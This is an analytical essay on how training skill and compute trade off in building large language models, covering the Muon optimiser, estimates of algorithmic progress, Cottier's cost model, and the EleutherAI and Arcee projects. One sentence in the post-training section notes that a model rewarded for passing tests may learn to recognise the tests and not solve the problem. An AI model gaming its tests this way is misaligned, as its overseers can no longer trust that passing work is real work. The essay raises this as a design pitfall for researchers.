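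Moonshot solved the first problem with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and was already standard with AdamW. It solved the second by multiplying each Muon update by

0.2 × √max(m, n)

where m and n are the matrix's height and width. The typical entry of UVᵀ is 1/√max(m, n), so larger matrices get smaller changes. The factor cancels this and makes the typical entry 0.2, about the size of an AdamW update. Developers can then use one learning rate for everything, including a rate they had already tuned for AdamW. With these changes Moonshot trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens, according to *MuonAll* (2025).

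Another fault appeared when Moonshot scaled up further. A Transformer computes a score from two vectors, a "query" and a "key", to set how much one token influences another. With Muon, some of these scores grew out of control, and jianyuh (2025) explains in *Read on Kimi-K2* that the usual remedy of capping them came too late in the calculation to help. Moonshot instead checked the largest score in each attention head (one of the parallel units that compute the scores) after every step. If that score S exceeds a limit τ, the program multiplies the matrices that produce the queries and keys by √(τ/S). For example, if the limit is 100 and the largest score is 400, both matrices shrink by half and the score falls to 100.

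*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that this version of Muon trained a 1-trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 also used Muon. The American start-up Arcee chose it too. According to *MeqMuon* (2026), DeepSeek kept Moonshot's scaling rule but used 0.18 in place of 0.2.

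Muon went from the contest to a model more than 8,000 times as large in less than a year, which shows that people outside the large laboratories can make advances that matter at the frontier. But the contestants could not have discovered the runaway scores. Moonshot found them because it had the chips to train large models and staff who could trace the problem to its cause. Tuning Muon also remains an unsolved problem. Jordan and colleagues advise that with μP-style scaling the learning rate should not need retuning as models grow, but slides from a talk that ELLIIT (2026), a Swedish research centre, put online begin with a colleague's complaint that Muon is very fast but "so hard to tune".

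The contest also gives some evidence about which skill produces such gains. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* separates the contest entries' savings in arithmetic from their gains in software speed. Better software made training only about 1.1 times faster between 2024 and 2026, and almost all the rest of the speedup came from methods that needed fewer FLOP. This suggests that, once good code is public, the remaining gains depend on knowledge of ML. It doesn't show that fast code is unimportant, because the original code was already highly optimised.

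### What is hard to write down

Moonshot's clipping rule replaced a judgement call with a few lines of code that anyone can now copy. But it helps only with spikes that have the same cause. When the loss jumps for another reason, staff still have to find the cause and decide whether to step in. Following a published recipe doesn't remove the problem either. Patel and Han saw gradients spike when they used their version of the GPT-3 recipe on the Pile, even though the recipe was at least five years old and their models were tiny.

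Data mixtures are even harder to pass on, partly because companies keep them private. The European Open Source AI Index lists Kimi K2's parameters and optimiser code as available, but not its training data or full training code. A published mixture would also help less than it seems, because the right proportions depend on what the developer wants the model to do, how large the model is, and how much text of each kind is available. Hugging Face's trouble with the recommended share of code shows the risk of borrowing a proportion from another model.

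In post-training, researchers have to design rewards, and they can easily reward the wrong thing. If a model earns points whenever its program passes a set of tests, it may learn to write programs that recognise the tests instead of solving the problem. If a task is so easy or so hard that every attempt gets the same score, the model has nothing to learn from. MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat* reports the view of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that training tasks improved over the previous two years mostly because the laboratories learned what to build. This is one outsider's opinion at second hand, and there is little public information to check it against, which suggests that much of this knowledge remains private.

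Ideas that laboratories don't publish often get out anyway, though they probably spread faster than the ability to use them. Schneider and Hauser (2024), in *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast*, asked two podcast hosts who follow the industry how these ideas get out. Shawn Wang said that people talk at parties in San Francisco and take what they know to their next job, since California doesn't enforce noncompete agreements. Alessio Fanelli thought that knowing the direction was not enough and that experience building such models counted for a lot. A researcher who leaves with a good idea may also join an employer that lacks the cluster or the systems engineers to make it work.

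### Judgement or more experiments

Some people conclude that research judgement is the bottleneck. They argue that a laboratory always has more ideas than chips to test them on, and small tests are unreliable, so progress depends on a few people who can tell which ideas deserve a large test. Suppose one idea in twenty works at full scale. A team that picks at random will need twenty large tests, on average, for each success. A researcher whose picks succeed one time in five will need only five, which has the same effect as quadrupling the computing power for tests. This saving matters far more when a test takes weeks on thousands of chips than in a contest where it takes three minutes.

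Others reply that plenty of people have decent judgement and that fast, reliable engineering is at least as valuable. An engineer who halves the computing each experiment needs can run twice as many on the same chips. Simply testing many options may be enough for some of the most valuable work. Patel and Han cite Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data look like things an automated researcher could find by training on successive versions and keeping the best. Human labour also seems affordable for small models. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimates very roughly that each further 1% improvement in the speed contest takes $2,500 of human labour. On a training run costing $100 million, a 1% saving would be worth $1 million if it carried over to the large model.

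Judgement still matters for that last condition, because more small experiments produce more candidates but do little to show which will work at scale. More compute helps by allowing larger tests, but no laboratory can afford to test everything at nearly full size. Research judgement therefore seems to matter most at the frontier, where tests are expensive and nobody has published the answer. A team content to follow can wait for someone else to run the expensive test, as DeepSeek could with Muon.

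Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects judgement to become more important. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said that another age of research would follow. He runs a company that raised $3 billion on roughly this belief, so he isn't neutral, but his view is reasonable if scaling up known methods brings smaller gains than it used to.

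### How fast recipes improve, and what a secret one is worth

Researchers measure progress in training methods by how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that

C = k × log F + b

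where C is the capability score, F is the training compute and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. The slope k is how much capability a given increase in compute brings. They estimated it from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, so a developer could reach the same score with a sixth of the compute after a year.

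The weak point is k, because its value is so uncertain. The first two Llama generations imply yearly gains of 5 and 4 times, but Llama 3.1 implies 20 times, and Ho and colleagues don't know why. Their full range is 1 to 50 times. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's later best guess is 10 times a year once post-training is included, though he admits his guess might change from one day to the next.

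*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three lower estimates, all about 3 or 4 times a year, including one by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate because it measures how quickly compute requirements fall after a model first reaches a given level of capability. A comment on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objects that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used unusually large amounts of compute for what they could do and so made later models look efficient by comparison.

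| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute needed | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 times | Public recipes and data, 2019–2025, on very small models |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | Selected changes in method, 2012–2023, extrapolated to larger models |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times (1–50) | Models at the frontier of capability |
| Epoch AI | 10 times (2–50) | All training, including post-training |
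| MIRI | 16–60 times | Later models catching up with a level already reached |

An earlier study credited better methods with a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold improvement, and 88% of that (on a logarithmic scale) came from two changes: the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a better balance between parameters and data. Both help more as compute grows. For a developer using only 10¹⁶ FLOP, better methods may have brought no more than a 20-fold gain over the decade, less than the improvement in hardware. The largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusion depends on extrapolating the curves by about five orders of magnitude. If the conclusion holds, a good training method helps a laboratory with a lot of compute far more than one with little, and a laboratory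 with little compute will struggle to discover that the method is good.

Better data may have contributed more to progress than better algorithms. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the progress researchers credit to algorithms comes from better training text. Patel and Han tested this by training small models on every combination of seven training recipes and seven datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better data brought a 12-fold gain, and better recipes brought a 3.7-fold gain. They warn against concluding that work on models mattered less, because much of it went into making very large runs possible. An experiment on small models can't measure that contribution.

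We can use these estimates to work out roughly how long a secret stays valuable. A private method that cuts compute by a factor of three, as DeepMind's finding did, puts its owner about seven months ahead if efficiency generally improves sixfold a year, or a full year ahead if it improves threefold. After that, a competitor using only the methods everyone else has by then will be just as efficient. The differences between companies at the end of 2025 were of a similar size. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models, from several companies, were within 0.2 points of each other on a scale where the frontier rose by 0.55 a year, a gap of about four months.

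The averages can't show how far ahead any one laboratory's methods are because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, some of the estimates assume that everyone has equally good methods at any time. But they suggest that secret methods lose their value quickly. A newcomer could hire someone who knows a rival's current training methods and nearly match it for a few months, but to keep up it would need people who can find the next improvement and enough compute to recognise it.

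## How expertise and computing power substitute for each other

A team that lacks skill can often make up for it with more chips. It gets less work out of each chip, runs more experiments before it finds settings that work, and repeats training runs that an experienced team would have got right the first time. This is expensive, but a rich newcomer may be able to afford it. It is hard to estimate how much a given shortage of skill costs, or to know whether money stops helping at some point.

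### A price for inexperience

Cottier wrote down a simple model of this trade as part of his 2022 research. He asked what it would take to train an equivalent of GPT-3 by May 2022, and started from the amount of training that a budget buys:

Q = B × F / C

Q is the computation in the final training run, in FLOP. B is the whole budget for compute, and C is the list price of one FLOP on a rented chip. F, which he called the talent factor, combines three things:

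F = U / (K × D)

U is utilisation. K is the project's total compute divided by the compute used in the final run, so a team that uses as much compute on experiments and failed runs as on the final run has a K of 2. D is the price the team pays as a share of the list price.

An A100, the chip Meta used for OPT-175B, cost $2.93 an hour to rent from Google and could perform 1.12 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in that hour at its theoretical peak. Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. A team that paid the list price, ran its chips at their peak and needed no experiments would have an F of 1 and would spend about $816,000. Dividing $816,000 by a team's actual budget gives the F it needs to train GPT-3 on that budget.

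| Budget | F needed | Values that would reach it | Team Cottier thought could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.82 | U = 0.5, K = 2, D = 0.3 | A leading laboratory with its own chips |
| $3 million | 0.27 | U = 0.4, K = 4, D = 0.35 | A start-up with at least $10 million in capital and four ML engineers, each with a year or more of full-time work on models with billions of parameters |
| $10 million | 0.08 | U = 0.3, K = 5, D = 0.63 | Four people with two years of such work between them |

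Cottier's summary puts the leading laboratory's budget at $2 million, with a range of $0.5 million to $5 million, but the calculation behind it uses $1 million. The difference matters because a team with $2 million needs an F of only 0.41. He was 70% confident that the model's implications were broadly right, allowing for a factor of two either way in the budgets and the teams, and the two figures are just within that margin.

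The leading laboratory's F is almost nine times that of the least experienced team. Higher utilisation accounts for a factor of 1.7, fewer experiments and failures for 2.5, and cheaper chips for 2.1. Cheaper chips aren't a skill, but Cottier included them because he thought the most talented teams tend to work for companies that own data centres. If the leading laboratory had to rent chips at the price the least experienced team pays, it would spend about $2.1 million on this model, compared with about $8.6 million for the least experienced team. Skill alone would therefore reduce the cost by a factor of four, saving about $6.5 million.

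Utilisation depends mostly on systems engineering, while K depends more on ML expertise, because a team keeps K low by knowing which settings to try and noticing early that a run has gone wrong. By Cottier's numbers, ML expertise therefore saves somewhat more than systems engineering does.

Cottier priced an ML engineer at $150,000 a year, so hiring ten for two years would cost $3 million, less than half of what their skill might save. Because U and K multiply the cost of the run, the saving grows with that cost, while the team's pay doesn't have to grow. On a project a hundred times larger, the same factor of four would save $650 million.

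### Where the model breaks down

The formula may overstate how far money can replace skill. Because it multiplies budget by skill, a large enough budget can make up for any shortage of skill, and a very unskilled team with an F of 0.008 would need $100 million. But a team that can't tell why its loss is climbing might never finish, however many chips it has.

Cottier also set a minimum outside the formula. Judging from the projects he had studied, he thought the core team (the people who directly produce and evaluate the model) needs at least two years of collective experience in training language models with billions of parameters, including expertise in training efficiency and debugging at that scale. Even the team in his $10 million case meets this minimum, so his estimates don't cover software engineers who are entirely new to ML. But the minimum is low. One person with two years' experience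 would meet it, as would four people with six months each, and experience with a 5-billion-parameter model would count. Money can apparently replace much of a team's experience, though perhaps not that of the first one or two people.

Cottier admitted several other faults in his model. Utilisation doesn't reliably rise with experience, since EleutherAI's volunteers reached 0.38, nearly the figure he assumed for the well-staffed start-up. The model ignores the difficulty of setting up an organisation. It also ignores time, although the less experienced team would probably need many more hours of work, and a team that takes a year longer may finish with an AI system nobody wants. He also thought the least experienced team couldn't get $10 million unless it worked inside a company or found a sponsor, such as a government agency.

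K is the least certain number in the model. For the large companies, Cottier generally assumed a value of about 3, with a range of 2 to 5, based on his intuition and one expert's opinion. The expert, a researcher at an industry laboratory, would not have been shocked if a team learning from scratch used ten times as much compute on investigation as on the final run. The projects with published figures used far less, with a K of about 1.5 for EleutherAI and about 1.6 for SmolLM3. But both teams had trained smaller models before, and Stella Biderman, one of EleutherAI's main contributors, told Cottier that her team largely knew what it was doing and had also "probably got a bit lucky."

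The most experienced companies have a high K, the opposite of what the model assumes. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024. It also uses stock-market filings to estimate the share for two Chinese companies over roughly the following year, at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Those shares correspond to a K of about 10 for OpenAI, 4 for MiniMax and 8 for Z.ai. The comparison is loose, because a company's total includes research for later models, the generation of synthetic training data, and models it never released. Chips also tend to sit idle more during experiments, so the gap between total and final-run compute is probably smaller in FLOP than in dollars.

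Even so, the direction makes sense. Experience helps a team that is copying a known model reach the final run with fewer experiments. A laboratory at the frontier doesn't know which of its ideas will work, and skilled staff give it more ideas worth testing. Denain and Wu point out that companies further back should need fewer experiments, because they can learn from published work, rumours and the leading models' outputs. MiniMax fits this expectation and Z.ai doesn't, but the figures cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, so they are not enough to confirm or reject it. Cottier's model is therefore a reasonable guide to the cost of catching up with a known result, but a poor guide to the cost of staying at the frontier.

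### What Meta saved by copying GPT-3

Meta's copy of GPT-3, OPT-175B, provides a test. Cottier compared the two projects, with 90% intervals for the costs.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |
| Compute for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |

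Better chips, more than what the field had learned in two years, explain most of the fall in cost. OpenAI had used Nvidia's V100, and Meta used its successor, the A100. Google rented out the two at similar prices when Cottier was writing, but the A100 had 2.5 times the peak speed and, in Meta's version, 2.5 times the memory, so a team needed fewer of them to hold the model. He estimated the combined advantage at up to a factor of six. The final training run became about seven times cheaper, so if Meta got the full benefit of the chips, only a factor of 1.2 remains for everything else, including skill. If it gained only the extra speed, the remaining factor is 2.8.

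Cottier calculated the total costs by assuming the same range of K for both companies, so we can't tell from the fall from $49 million to $6 million whether Meta needed fewer experiments than OpenAI did.

Meta needed less than half as many people, and better chips don't explain this so well. Cottier's headcounts could be wrong by half, but the difference is large and has an obvious cause, which is that published knowledge had taken the place of people. Meta could build on Nvidia's Megatron-LM, and it knew from the start what size of model to build and that it would work. DeepMind's scaling result, which came too late for Meta, would have cut the compute needed by a further factor of three. Across all the projects, Cottier estimated that a team needed about ten people (range 4 to 20) to produce a GPT-3 equivalent by May 2022.

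### What researchers say they are short of

Cottier had to infer the trade-off from a few projects. In June and July 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, asked researchers about it directly. The team compiled one list of 27,172 people at American institutions who had published in leading AI journals or conferences between 2016 and 2021, and another of 3,894 people with AI jobs in industry, found through LinkedIn (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024, *Resource Democratization*). The survey received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones.

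Thinking of the project that had contributed most to their field in the past five years, 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to it, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their current project's budget doubled, 52% said they would hire people first, while about a fifth would first buy compute and about a fifth data. Respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects more often because they lacked researchers than because they lacked compute, and 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute.

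These answers give less support to ML expertise than they seem to. The 52% who would hire people chose either "hiring researchers" or "hiring more programmers or engineers", and Gelles and colleagues report the two together, so the figure doesn't show whether an ML researcher is more useful than a good software engineer. Also, few people would deny that skill was important to the best project of their career.

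The sample is a bigger problem. Two thirds of those who completed the survey worked in universities. Only 120 worked in industry, most of them for large employers, which may not be frontier laboratories. If the team invited everyone on both lists, fewer than 2% replied. People also choose projects that suit the chips they have, and one respondent reported doing so deliberately. So someone who has given up on training large models won't report that a lack of compute got in the way.

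The heaviest users of compute, however, worried more about having enough of it in future and, according to CSET's summary of the survey, more often made it their first choice for spending extra money. Gelles and colleagues accept that compute holds back progress on the largest general models, but say that this affects only a small minority of AI researchers, which is the group that builds frontier systems.

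Similarly, when asked about the whole field, 59% of respondents strongly agreed that more compute had driven progress over the past decade, while only 32% strongly agreed that more researchers had. Most respondents thus considered skill most important in their own work but credited compute most for the field's progress. Both views can be correct if most projects are small and a few very large ones produced much of that progress.

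### How easily one replaces the other

Economists have a measure for this kind of trade, the elasticity of substitution:

σ = % change in compute per researcher / % change in a researcher's pay relative to the price of compute

Suppose researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2, companies will use about four times as much compute per researcher, because compute can replace much of the researchers' work. If σ is 0, they won't change the mix, because an extra chip is useless without a person to direct it. Economists call the two inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

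A standard formula shows what this means for a company's research output E, given its research compute R and its labour L:

E = [γ × R^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute. Take a company with R = 1, L = 1 and γ = 0.5, and give it ten times as many chips but no more researchers. If σ is 2, its output rises 4.3 times, and more chips will always raise it further. If σ is 0.5, its output rises only 1.8 times, and no number of chips can more than double it. A newcomer with a lot of money but few researchers would therefore do well if σ is 2 and badly if it is 0.5. By multiplying budget by skill, Cottier in effect assumed σ = 1, which lies between these two cases.

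Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They wanted to know whether AI systems that could do research would speed up progress without more chips, but their estimates apply to human researchers too. If a company keeps its costs down, then

ln(R/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

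where w is the average wage and r the price of compute. They could therefore read σ off a graph of compute per employee against relative prices. The answer was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. On that estimate, doubling the relative price of labour leads companies to use six times as much compute per person.

A FLOP of research compute may become less useful as models grow, because learning about a larger model takes a larger experiment. They therefore replaced R with the number of experiments near the frontier's scale that a company could run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute of its main training runs. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value near zero would mean that people and large experiments are almost perfect complements.

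The two results conflict because they use different prices, which moved in opposite directions relative to wages. A unit of compute became far cheaper, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, which suggests they were substituting compute for labor. But models grew so fast that a single experiment near the frontier's scale became more expensive, and companies spent a growing share on those experiments too. When spending shifts toward something as its price rises, it is usually because buyers can't easily substitute something else for it.

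| Data used | σ, counting compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 yearly observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu say these checks leave the picture much the same, but in the last row the first estimate falls below 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements. The data are also weak. Headcounts include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year, because the news site The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's figures, however, imply that OpenAI spent nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final runs that year. An incorrect ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant. But Whitfill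 and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed, because they had in effect held the number of large experiments constant.

The right estimate depends on how far a laboratory can trust small experiments. Whitfill and Wu represent this with a number, x. If researchers can learn as much from a test a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000, and the same chips provide a thousand times as many useful experiments. They treat x as fixed, but research judgement is partly the ability to raise it. That kind of expertise substitutes for compute even if additional staff do not. The estimates can't show this because they count all employees equally, whether they are ML researchers or software engineers.

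Better data have yet to appear. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, still list how laboratories split their R&D spending between people, data and compute among the biggest unknowns, and ask companies to publish it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likewise says experimental compute "could be a strong complement" to research labour, and leaves a full account to later work.

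### How much of the money goes to people

Company accounts give at least a rough idea of how spending is split between staff and computing power. Epoch AI collected figures for three companies in 2025, using press reports for Anthropic and stock-market filings for MiniMax and Z.ai. Staff costs include pay in shares.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Compute for serving users | Staff | Other |
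|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 42% | 28% | 30% (staff and other together) | – |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% |

These are shares of each company's total spending. Counting only staff and R&D compute, and leaving out the compute that serves users, comes closer to the cost of developing models. Staff then make up about 25% of the total at MiniMax, 28% at Z.ai, and at most 41% at Anthropic. These shares are probably still too high, because they include the pay of sales and office staff and leave out other development costs, such as buying data. The Anthropic figures are the least certain, because they come from projections that The Information reported near the end of the year.

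The share spent on staff has probably fallen since. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and staff costs would have to grow just as fast to keep the same share.

Although people account for a small share of the costs, their work determines how much the rest of the money buys. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, so making that compute go 1% further would have saved roughly $41 million. A researcher with good judgement might achieve this, as might an engineer with no knowledge of ML who raised utilisation from 0.40 to 0.404 across the same chips.

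## Volunteers and start-ups that trained large models

Cottier estimated what inexperience would cost a team that tried to train a large model. EleutherAI trained one in 2022, and the American start-up Arcee AI did so over the winter of 2025–26. Neither had trained a model of that size before, and both described the work in unusual detail. EleutherAI had almost no money and Arcee spent $20 million, so comparing them helps show which knowledge money can replace and which a team still needs.

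### EleutherAI, 2020–2022

Independent researchers founded EleutherAI in 2020. Biderman, its executive director, later told a US Senate forum that the founders expected technology like GPT-3 to be the future of AI and felt that OpenAI's decision not to release it stifled innovation. Black told Cottier that the group's founding goal was to replicate GPT-3.

The members had no funding, but they had experience with language models. Connor Leahy, a founder, had already tried to replicate GPT-2 as a personal project, on chips that Google lent to researchers. According to VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, his code became GPT-Neo, the group's first family of models. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, followed in 2021. During this period the group also built the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text, and a program for testing models, according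 to its retrospective, *EleutherAI* (2022). By the time the group began GPT-NeoX-20B, it had practised nearly every stage of the work at a smaller scale.

Biderman thought this practice mattered a great deal. She told Cottier that the team had trained several models with 1 to 4 billion parameters before GPT-J. The step from GPT-J to GPT-NeoX-20B was also fairly small, with the parameter count growing a little more than threefold.

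GPT-J changed the Transformer layer in a way that Google later adopted for PaLM, a model 90 times its size. Each layer has two parts: attention, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In GPT-3, the feed-forward network runs after attention and uses its result. GPT-J gives both parts the same input, runs them side by side and adds their results. When several chips share a layer, they can then combine their partial results once instead of twice, which saves time. People without a laboratory behind them had found a useful improvement, as the entrants to the speed contest later did with Muon.

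The paper on GPT-NeoX-20B has 17 authors, but Black did most of the work. Biderman contributed less than half as much as he did, and the others progressively less. The group took GPT-3's general design from OpenAI's paper, built their training code on Nvidia's and Microsoft's open software, and used published scaling laws to weigh the size of the model against the amount of text. They also spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. That advice was free, but it isn't available to everyone, and it makes the group a poor example of what people can learn from papers alone.

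The group got its chips from sponsors. Google provided so few that the group calculated it would take more than two years to train a model like GPT-3 on them. CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computing power, then offered its hardware in exchange for an open model that its customers could use. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier calls such sponsorship the most important factor so far in bringing groups with few resources close to GPT-3's capabilities.

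Cottier estimated that the final run took 9.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 0.3 times GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³. (His text has "roughly 3x that of GPT-3", evidently a slip.) A summary of the same research gives only 5.0 × 10²². At the higher figure, given the utilisation the team achieved and the rental price Cottier used elsewhere, the computing for the run would have cost about $650,000 to rent, or nearly $1 million with the earlier experiments. The lower figure roughly halves both amounts. Black said the group itself spent essentially nothing.

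EleutherAI's volunteers finished training GPT-NeoX-20B in January 2022, twenty months after OpenAI published GPT-3, and their model was clearly worse than GPT-3. DeepMind had trained a better model than GPT-3 by December 2020, and Cottier estimates that Google finished training PaLM, which has 27 times as many parameters as GPT-NeoX-20B, in late 2021. GPT-NeoX-20B was too far behind to count as near-frontier. As far as its developers knew, though, it was the largest model of its type that anyone could download, excluding mixture-of-experts models.

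GPT-NeoX-20B was, however, good for its size. Black and colleagues found that including five worked examples in the prompt improved its results far more than those of GPT-3 and FairSeq models of similar size. The comparison favours GPT-NeoX-20B, which was newer and trained on different text, but it gives no sign that the volunteers trained the model badly. The model trailed the frontier mainly because it was trained with less compute.

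### Could not, or chose not to

EleutherAI set out to match GPT-3 but stopped at a model a ninth of its size. Cottier counts the project as a failed attempt at replication. Black said the team lacked compute more than talent. From this, Cottier concluded with 65% confidence that the team could have replicated GPT-3 by February 2022 if it had had enough compute. He added that people who haven't trained such a model are more likely to underestimate the work than to overestimate it.

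If the volunteers lacked the skill to train a model with 175 billion parameters, their project shows how far a little experience can take a team. If they lacked only the chips, the project doesn't show the limit of their skill.

Arithmetic supports Black. The team had 96 chips, each performing 117 trillion FLOP per second, and training GPT-3 on them would have taken nearly eleven months even without interruptions. Choosing a smaller model was sensible, but the team had little choice with that hardware. Within weeks of the smaller model's announcement, DeepMind published its scaling result, which cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 to 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP. The same 96 chips could have done that in three and a half months, provided the group found about a trillion tokens of text. By December 2022, Cottier thought a group like EleutherAI could do it. The group's prospects had improved because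 of DeepMind's published result, not because the volunteers had become more skilled.

A copy of GPT-3 at its original size would also have been a harder engineering job. Each copy of GPT-NeoX-20B fitted into one server, so only gradients travelled over the network. The team would have had to split each copy of a 175-billion-parameter model across at least four servers of the kind Meta used. The loss might also have risen during training, as it did with OPT-175B, forcing Meta's staff to intervene repeatedly. Biderman later became a leading contributor to BLOOM, a model about as large as GPT-3, so at least one member of the team could do useful work at that scale. But Hugging Face led the engineering on BLOOM, and French state agencies gave compute worth about $3.4 million. Black's claim is plausible, but nobody tested it.

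### Arcee AI, 2025–2026

Arcee began in 2023 by doing only post-training, adapting open models such as Llama and Mistral for large organisations. Lucas Atkins, its chief technology officer, told the newsletter and podcast Interconnects that 64 H100 chips had been enough for this. The business depended on other companies' models, which became a problem when Meta retreated from open models and many American customers refused to use Chinese ones. According to Arcee AI's *The Trinity Manifesto*, this dependence was also a technical problem, because further post-training brought less and less improvement on some demanding tasks, and the remaining failures pointed to abilities that the underlying model lacked.

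The staff therefore knew a lot about ML but had little experience with pretraining. Their first attempt was AFM-4.5B, released in July 2025, which the company described as its "can we do this at all" experiment. They decided almost immediately to build a model nearly a hundred times as large, and finished it six months later. When the company announced that model, it said that at the start it had "never pretrained anything remotely like this before".

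Of Arcee's roughly 30 staff, 13 worked on the model every day. They had previously served customers, so the company gave up most of that work and its revenue. Arcee put the total cost at $20 million, covering compute, salaries, data, storage and operations for four models. VentureBeat reports that the company had just under $50 million in total capital, so the effort used about 40% of it, and a second attempt would have taken at least two thirds of the rest. But Mark McQuade, the chief executive, told Interconnects that Arcee had committed 65% to 70% of its capital, in which case it couldn't have afforded a second attempt.

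The models' training compute is approximately 6 × active parameters × tokens. Only active parameters count, because in a mixture-of-experts model each token uses only part of the network.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFM-4.5B | 4.5 billion | 4.5 billion | 8 trillion | 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Trinity Nano | 6 billion | 1 billion | 10 trillion | 0.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
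| Trinity Mini | 26 billion | 3 billion | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 13 × 10²³ FLOP |

AFM-4.5B, which the company trained to test whether it could pretrain a model at all, took more than twice as much compute as GPT-NeoX-20B. Chips had become much faster by 2025, and a start-up could now do, as practice, a training run that a volunteer group in 2022 could manage only with a sponsor.

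### How Arcee reduced the risk

Trinity Mini was mainly preparation for Trinity Large. Atkins said AFM-4.5B had taught the company that a team can have everything it needs on paper and still run into great difficulty. Mini let the company learn, at an affordable cost, how to train a mixture-of-experts model efficiently. Nano began as a side experiment in spare compute time. Both models trained on 512 chips, Nano for a little over 30 days and Mini for about 45. Both also used the Muon optimizer, the company's riskiest choice, so it had tried Muon twice before the main run.

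Arcee copied most of its methods. The team spent about two months choosing an architecture from published work. Atkins said a method qualified if another laboratory had used it, a reputable group had proposed it, or the experiments in the paper were convincing enough. They adopted the Muon optimiser because Moonshot had just trained Kimi K2 with it. Nobody had published a comparison with Adam at that size, but Kimi K2 showed that Muon could at least produce a good model. Arcee normalised the queries and keys to guard against the runaway attention scores that Moonshot had encountered, and there was evidence from GLM-4.5 that this worked through a full training run. It took the design of the model's experts and the method of balancing them from DeepSeek.

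Some of this knowledge came from published model files rather than papers. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, note that one multiplier in their design matches a setting in the files of xAI's first two Grok models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can look up such settings, including a start-up that could not have paid for the experiments behind them.

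Picking from the literature still took ML expertise. Thousands of papers make recommendations, most of which wouldn't have helped. Arcee had enough judgement to recognise good evidence that others had produced. Cottier's estimates suggest that a less experienced team runs extra experiments. Arcee largely avoided this by relying on experiments that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu had already run.

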